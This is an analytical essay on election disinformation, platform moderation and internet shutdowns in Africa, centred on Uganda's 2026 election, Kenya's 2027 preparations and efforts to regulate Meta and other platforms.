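Fact-checkers come last, and they deal with falsehoods rather than hate speech or threats. They research a claim and publish a verdict, and the platform decides what to do with the post. This takes time and depends on language. In 2022 the African Fact-Checking Alliance and Meta started a one-year programme in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Niger to develop fact-checkers who could work in local languages. The earlier stages hardly apply on private messaging apps, because the companies can't moderate the messages directly. A chatbot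 that answers users' questions may be more useful there than a better classifier.

### The charge of under-investment

In 2024 CIPESA wrote that platforms such as Facebook and X "are often accused" of devoting "minuscule resources" to moderation in Africa compared with the United States and Europe. It said the platforms relied heavily on algorithms and hired too few African moderators. Nanfuka and colleagues wrote that the platforms' parent companies had not invested significantly in moderating content in African languages. The Partnership on AI also found that platforms offered too little language support and worked too little with local governments and civil society.

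The charge is plausible, particularly after Tigray, but CIPESA supports it with examples and doesn't give the companies' budgets, the number of moderators they employ for Africa, or the languages those moderators read. The closest figure comes from a 2022 report on the internet's languages, cited by CIPESA, which found that more than 90% of Africans had to switch to a second language to use the main platforms. That figure is about the languages in which people can use a platform, and a company might have moderators for a language its menus don't offer, or menus in a language its moderators don't read.

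At least one company seems to have replied, since the headline of Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Using technology during elections* mentions a company response. The summary below the headline neither names the company nor gives its answer, so the companies' general election programmes are the nearest thing to a defence.

In 2024, 27 technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a one-year commitment to improve how they detected deceptive AI content and traced its origin, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025). Google restricted what its Gemini chatbot would say about elections, and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send users to outside sources when they asked about voting in certain elections. The Center also notes that companies had recently cut their trust and safety teams. CIPESA adds that platforms set up election centres in some African countries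 but not all. We can't tell from these measures whether a platform had enough people who could read Tigrinya or Hausa.

### Meta's account of 2024 and its fact-checking programme

Meta said that the feared effect of AI on the 2024 elections had not fully materialised. CIPESA had written much the same in September 2024. In *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, also found that the "deepfake election" had not happened, but argued that the mixture of crude fakes, synthetic content and algorithms that spread them was still eroding public trust.

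They disagree more about how reassuring this is. Allen and Nehring found comparatively few deepfakes in many African countries and linked this to expensive and patchy internet access. If they are right, the low numbers are weak evidence of how well platforms moderate, and could rise as more people get online. The Partnership on AI also found that local candidates were often more vulnerable than national ones because they had fewer resources to fight back. Fact-checkers may never see a fake about a council candidate in a small town.

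Outsiders also have trouble checking Meta's claims. In August 2024 the company closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, and replaced it with a library open only to academics and nonprofit researchers. X charged between USD 42,000 and USD 210,000 a month for access to its data, and TikTok limited research access to institutions in the United States and parts of Europe. These restrictions make it hard for African researchers to find fakes that nobody has reported.

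In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its independent fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users on misleading posts. The programme continued in Africa, where Africa Check was still publishing checks under it that September. CIPESA's 2025 report cites some of these, including one of a claim that Finland had labelled Nigeria's defence chief a terrorist. Gerhäusser and Schwikowski therefore overgeneralised when they wrote in February that Facebook had moved to scrap fact-checking, without limiting this to the United States.

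The programme continued in Africa for at least several months after the American announcement, but it is uncertain whether it still runs there at the end of 2026. If Meta replaced it with user notes, it would face a similar language problem, because it would need enough volunteers to write and rate notes in each language.

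## Uganda's 2026 election, Kenya's 2027 vote and the proposed remedies

By the time Uganda voted again, on 15 January 2026, much of the campaign had moved to TikTok, where some of the fakes were made with AI. One AI-generated image accompanied a false story that an emergency flight had taken Rebecca Kadaga, a former speaker of parliament, to a hospital in Nairobi. Most people who commented wished her a quick recovery. Global Voices' *Women politicians face tech-facilitated violence in Uganda's 2026 elections* (2026) reports that deepfakes about the current speaker, Anita Among, also circulated, and attributes them to members of the opposition.

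Many of the attacks on women candidates needed no AI. When Nawaya Gloria, who was born with HIV, announced that she would run for a youth seat, a former university head posted a reply suggesting that young women enter parliament to have sex with male MPs. Yvonne Mpambara, who hoped to run for president, faced claims that she was a Rwandan spy and was sleeping with Rwanda's president. Fact-checkers could have exposed the hospital picture, but insults about a woman's motives give them little to check. Global Voices gives examples rather than a count, so it is unclear how common either kind of attack was.

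### The shutdown

On 13 January the regulator, the Uganda Communications Commission (UCC), ordered providers to cut public internet access from 18:00. Nanfuka (2026) writes in *Navigating The Aftermath of Uganda's Internet Shutdown* that the order also stopped the sale of new SIM cards and blocked some data roaming. It exempted some services, including national hospitals, core banking systems and the Electoral Commission's secure portals. The digital rights group Unwanted Witness wrote for APC that Ugandans learned of the order from a leaked copy.

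The UCC's head, Nyombi Thembo, and the top civil servant at the ICT ministry, Aminah Zawedde, had dismissed rumours of a shutdown as "false and misleading". But in early January the satellite provider Starlink had switched off its Ugandan terminals after a directive from the UCC. Starlink's lack of a local licence gave the UCC a legal reason to act, but the directive also removed one way around a blackout.

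Partial internet access returned on the night of 17 January, but OONI (2026), which measures internet censorship, found that WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X remained blocked. Unwanted Witness and the Women of Uganda Network report in *No Signal, No Voice* (2026) that full access returned only on 26 January. They estimate that the four-day blackout disrupted digital transactions worth 1.4 trillion shillings, or about USD 390 million. The economic loss was probably smaller, since people could make some of those payments later or in cash.

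The UCC said security bodies had recommended the shutdown to limit misinformation and disinformation, reduce the risk of electoral fraud and prevent incitement to violence. False reports spread anyway. Reporters confirmed that police had gone to Bobi Wine's home, but they could not confirm a rumour that he had been kidnapped. AI footage of a helicopter above his house circulated despite the shutdown, according to ISS Today's *Did Uganda's internet shutdowns during elections backfire?*. Editors said they struggled to verify reports of shootings and abductions. The Electoral Commission did not issue its own warnings about false content on social media until days after the results.

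### Online activity and turnout

Turnout was 52.5%, according to The Citizen's *Museveni declared winner of Uganda election, extending rule beyond 40 years* (2026). It was the lowest on record for a presidential election. In April the House of Seshat, one of CIPESA's grantees, published a study of political activity online. The researchers analysed more than 1.1 million posts, mostly from TikTok, and observed online discussions for ten weeks, according to Musoke's *Memes, shutdowns and Museveni's seventh term* (2026).

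The researchers found that most people watched or shared political content, but few wrote any. Retweets made up nearly half of political activity on X, and 20 accounts attracted more than 82% of the political engagement observed on TikTok. The TikTok figure may overstate how concentrated the debate was, because the researchers had selected about 100 influential accounts on each platform. Comparisons of the periods before and after the vote are also unreliable, since the "post-election" data began on 1 December, six weeks before polling day.

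Nanfuka, who worked on the study, told Musoke that Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrote more than 2,000 posts in the weeks after the election and was the most active account in Ugandan political discussion there. That period is hard to reconcile with the dataset, which ended on 22 January, a week after the vote. Grok answers users who tag it, so a high count mostly shows how often people asked it something. Gilbert Beyamba, co-founder of the House of Seshat, made a more worrying claim, that users trusted and shared Grok's answers even when they contained factual errors. Neither Nanfuka nor Beyamba gives an error rate.

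Nanfuka also said that growing internet use had not led to "meaningful democratic participation", and pointed to the low turnout. Internet use did grow and turnout was low, but the study did not record who voted, so it can't show that people who followed politics online were less likely to vote, or that scrolling had replaced voting.

There are other explanations. Officials suspended the biometric kits meant to verify voters, and polling in much of the country began late in the morning. Voters had about six hours instead of ten, according to The Independent's *UGANDA* (2026). Fewer than one in three registered voters voted in Kampala, compared with nearly three in four in Ankole. The blackout was nationwide, so it cannot explain that gap by itself, although it may have mattered more in the capital. Fear may have reduced both voting and posting. Livingstone Sewanyana, who heads a Ugandan human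 rights group, told The Durango Herald that tension had kept some people from taking part, and the activist Godwin Toko told Musoke that arrests over social media posts had made people avoid politics online.

### Digital identity and the 2026 annual report

The failure of the biometric kits is relevant to CIPESA's latest annual study, which is about digital public infrastructure rather than AI. The study covers 11 countries, including Uganda and Kenya, according to CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2026 Report Launched at FIFAfrica26* (2026). In an article about the findings, republished by CIPESA, Winnie Kamau (2026) writes that identity systems are becoming more closely tied to elections and telecommunications. An error in someone's identity record could then cause trouble in several places at once, and a single network failure could disrupt identity checks, payments and public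 services.

Uganda's Electoral Commission acknowledged that some functions of its kits needed the internet, so the shutdown may have contributed to the kits' failure. But Nanfuka does not show that it did, and the order exempted the Commission's secure portals. Officials checked voters by hand instead. CIPESA recommends that governments keep such non-digital alternatives for essential services, and that civil society and the media investigate the digital systems used in elections. It also found that misogynistic disinformation can discourage women from taking part in politics, which is consistent with what Uganda's candidates experienced.

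### Kalemera's remarks in Nairobi

In February 2026 Kalemera opened a discussion in Nairobi about Kenya's general election, due in August 2027. The National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a Kenyan state body, organised the meeting with CIPESA. Electoral officials, law enforcement, regulators and media representatives took part. Lyndcey Oriko paraphrases Kalemera's remarks in an account for CIPESA (2026).

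Kalemera stressed the need to balance electoral integrity and national security with protecting civic space, meaning people's freedom to organise, speak and criticise. She wanted institutions to keep prioritising free speech, access to information and participation while they dealt with digital risks. She also called for closer collaboration, responsible sharing of content and ways to include citizens, especially young people, in the discussion.

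Kalemera's remarks were sensible for an audience that included police and regulators. Kenya had its first nationwide internet shutdown in June 2024, during protests against a finance bill, and in January 2025 the incoming ICT minister promised to be ready to order another if national security required it. But her remarks are general, and Oriko does not record her view on what officials should do when a false post seems likely to start violence, or who should decide.

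Other speakers said more about detection. Daniel Odongo of Ushahidi, a Kenyan technology organisation, argued that misinformation often follows predictable patterns across platforms, so real-time monitoring could catch it early. Ken Williams Nyakomitah of Kenya's police oversight authority wanted agencies to share information quickly and avoid duplicating each other's work. Oriko also reports that unnamed participants worried that deepfakes were becoming hard to detect and could distort voters' beliefs. Oriko attributes none of these points to Kalemera.

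### How the remedies would work

CIPESA makes its fullest recent proposals on platforms in a policy brief, *Platform Governance in Africa* (2026). In a post for CIPESA, Reyhana Masters reports further recommendations from a regional meeting of judges, regulators, police and human rights institutions, held the same month as the Nairobi meeting. Neither the brief nor the post credits any of the proposals to Kalemera.

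CIPESA wants platforms to explain how their automated systems recommend, rank and remove posts, and to let regulators and independent researchers test those systems in different languages. With enough data, a researcher could look for accounts that repeatedly publish the same message within minutes of one another, or compare how long reported posts stay up in Luganda and in English. Disclosure of political advertising would show who paid for a message but would miss influencers who take private payments, so Masters also calls for campaigns to reveal who funds and sponsors their coordinated online work.

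The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR), the continent's main human rights body, is drafting guidelines that could help. Its Resolution 630 calls for African researchers, regulators and civil society to have equitable access to platform data, according to Ainembabazi. The resolution also orders guidelines to help states monitor technology companies' duty to maintain information integrity through independent fact-checking, according to its title as quoted in the Press Council of South Africa's *African Commission Resolutions on public interest content, information integrity welcomed*. The ACHPR reviewed a draft in July 2026 and is taking public comments until 21 December, according to Namumba's *Information Integrity as Africa Shapes Digital Platforms Governance* (2026). The guidelines will not bind companies directly, so their effect will depend largely on whether governments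 adopt them and monitor the companies rather than their own critics.

Platforms also need staff who understand local languages, which data would not give them. CIPESA describes how Facebook left up posts targeting Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor, after his son had reported them, and removed them only after gunmen had killed the professor. A moderator who knew the language and the conflict might have recognised the danger in time. The brief's seven policy priorities do not include hiring more such moderators. The closest is a proposal to let outsiders assess automated systems across languages.

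Fact-checking and media literacy put more of the work on the public. In February 2026 the House of Seshat trained young women politicians and others to search for the original of an image, detect AI-generated content and check who owned a website. *After the Ballots* (House of Seshat, 2026) reports that one woman who had just run for office said false stories had crossed the country while her team was still drafting a reply. Participants suggested forming networks to share corrections and making fact-checks more entertaining for young voters. These ideas might get corrections to more people, but the corrections would still come after the false story.

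Coordination between agencies is supposed to save time. Participants in Nairobi wanted protocols that set out in advance how institutions should respond to a digital threat. An electoral commission could then correct a false polling date while the police dealt with a threat against a candidate. But the same arrangement could also help officials share the names of critics. Oriko writes that the response should respect rights but does not say who would check that it did.

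Masters's account is most specific about law. Participants wanted legislators to avoid vague offences such as "false news", provide for independent oversight and add sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless parliament renews it. Judges would strike down any restriction that lacked a basis in law, a legitimate aim or a proportionate effect, and would require evidence of coordinated manipulation before accepting claims about public disorder. Police would focus on organised fraud and child exploitation rather than individual opinions.

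Nigeria's 2022 code of practice for platforms offers another way to protect ordinary users. The study *Digital policy and Nigeria's platform code of practice* describes it as a shift from regulating users to placing duties of care on platforms. This could reduce arrests, but companies might also remove lawful posts to avoid penalties.

### The case for stronger powers

Governments have a reasonable argument for acting quickly. CIPESA itself writes that coordinated disinformation can reach large audiences within minutes and that moderators and fact-checkers usually respond after the damage is done. It cites a 2025 campaign in Kenya that falsely blamed politicians from the Mount Kenya region for protests and drew 150,000 views in under two weeks. A rumour that police have kidnapped a candidate could lead to deaths before anyone checks it. African governments also complain that Meta is slow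 to answer their requests, and a regulator that cannot get a post removed may see blocking the platform as its only effective option.

Ugandan officials say that restrictions on online speech protect national stability, according to Nile Post's *Digital Expression in Uganda's 2025 Election Landscape*. Nanfuka reports that Zawedde said nobody should use the media to stir up violence, spread misinformation or damage trust in the election.

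CIPESA accepts that manipulation does harm but objects to governments using it to justify restrictive policies. It stressed this at a regional meeting in Dakar, which it describes in *Forum Explores How Foreign Interference Threatens Information Integrity in Africa*. Victor Kapiyo of CIPESA told the meeting that vague terms such as "false news" create "a net so wide that legitimate criticism can be trapped within it".

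Cameroon's restrictions on online news and internet access can reinforce each other. Under its law, people who publish news online can be imprisoned if they can't prove that it is true. The authorities also disrupted connectivity during the 2025 election, according to the Centre for Human Rights' *Internet shutdowns during protests and elections*. A journalist cut off from sources and documents would find it harder to prove a true story and would be easier to punish for publishing it. In Resolution 655, the ACHPR expressed concern about human rights violations during that election and Tanzania's. It also recognised that AI and disinformation can damage elections, and CIPESA welcomed its repeated call for governments to respect internet freedom.

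People in Uganda worry about being monitored even when the internet is on. Thembo warned anyone trying to get around the restrictions that the regulator could "directly target your device" and keep it off the network. Some journalists told ISS Today that they had censored themselves. The House of Seshat found that Ugandans used coded language, such as "drone" for the vans they associate with abductions by the state. These codes help people speak more safely, but they also make public debate harder to follow and probably harder for fact-checkers to monitor.

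The UCC cited protection against fraud as one reason for the Ugandan shutdown, but the shutdown also weakened that protection. Unwanted Witness reports that it disrupted coordination among election observers and limited real-time reporting. The ACHPR (2026) sent the government a letter of appeal the day after the shutdown began, and EEAS's *Uganda* (2026) records the European Union's support for African observers' concerns. But the African Union Commission commended the conduct of the election, so international criticism was less united than CIPESA's posts might suggest.

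Courts have limited such powers elsewhere. In July 2026, Mozambique's Constitutional Council struck down 18 provisions of a decree that let the telecommunications regulator monitor communications, collect data and intervene in networks. CIPESA's *Mozambique's Internet Shutdown Case* (2026) explains that the government had created these powers by regulation, although only parliament could do so. A government with a loyal majority can meet that objection by passing a law. The West African regional court went further in a 2023 ruling against Guinea, requiring restrictions to be necessary and proportionate as well as lawful. Uganda is outside that court's jurisdiction, but human rights lawyers have sued the UCC and telecoms companies in Kampala over the 2026 shutdown.

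### Regulating platforms in Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda

Nigeria's case against Meta shows that a regulator can win without getting much visible change. The country's consumer protection commission fined Meta USD 220 million in July 2024 for taking users' data without consent, abusing its market position and treating Nigerians worse than users elsewhere. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025 and ordered Meta to restore users' control over consent. Meta threatened to leave Nigeria, but its services were still running when the payment deadline passed in June, and neither side had said publicly whether Meta had paid. In October, Meta settled a separate USD 32.8 million fine with the data protection regulator. These cases could restrict how Meta uses Nigerians' data, but they do not require it to moderate Hausa content better or open its data to election researchers.

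South Africa secured more concrete commitments from platforms. After a two-year inquiry into how platforms affect local journalism, its Competition Commission obtained a package worth 688 million rand (about USD 41.6 million) from Google, and new ways for publishers to earn money on Meta, TikTok and Microsoft services. The commitments are binding and monitored by a dedicated unit, and companies that don't comply could face a levy of 5 to 10% on digital advertising revenue. X did not take part in the negotiations and faced separate remedies. Better-funded newsrooms could do more reporting and fact-checking, which supports part of CIPESA's approach. But the inquiry was about funding journalism, and it is too early to know whether the commitments will make voters better informed.

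Uganda's block on Facebook, imposed after the company removed the pro-government network in January 2021, has mainly hurt Ugandans. Meta told officials that its earnings in the country were "negligible". The block also did not keep manipulation out of the next election. TikTok grew to carry about 56% of social media data traffic by late 2025, and people posted the fake picture of Kadaga there. The government confirmed in March 2026 that the ban would stay. CIPESA writes that there were signs in June of access returning, but it cites the March article about keeping the ban, so this claim needs better evidence.

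CIPESA concludes that market size often matters more than the design of a regulation. This explanation is plausible, but CIPESA compares three countries that used different laws for different purposes, so it can't separate the two factors. In its comparison with Meta's finances, it wrongly gives the company's 2024 profit as USD 134.3 billion, when Meta reported about USD 62 billion. Most African economies are smaller than the correct figure too, so the comparison still holds.

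This is why CIPESA favours regional action. The competition commission of COMESA, a bloc of 21 countries in eastern and southern Africa, is investigating Meta's data collection, advertising practices and market power. Meta could do without Uganda, but it would find it harder to give up 21 markets at once. The investigation is at an early stage, and member states would have to help enforce any decision. Because the case concerns competition, a ruling against Meta would not settle how the company should handle a deepfake in the last week of Kenya's campaign.
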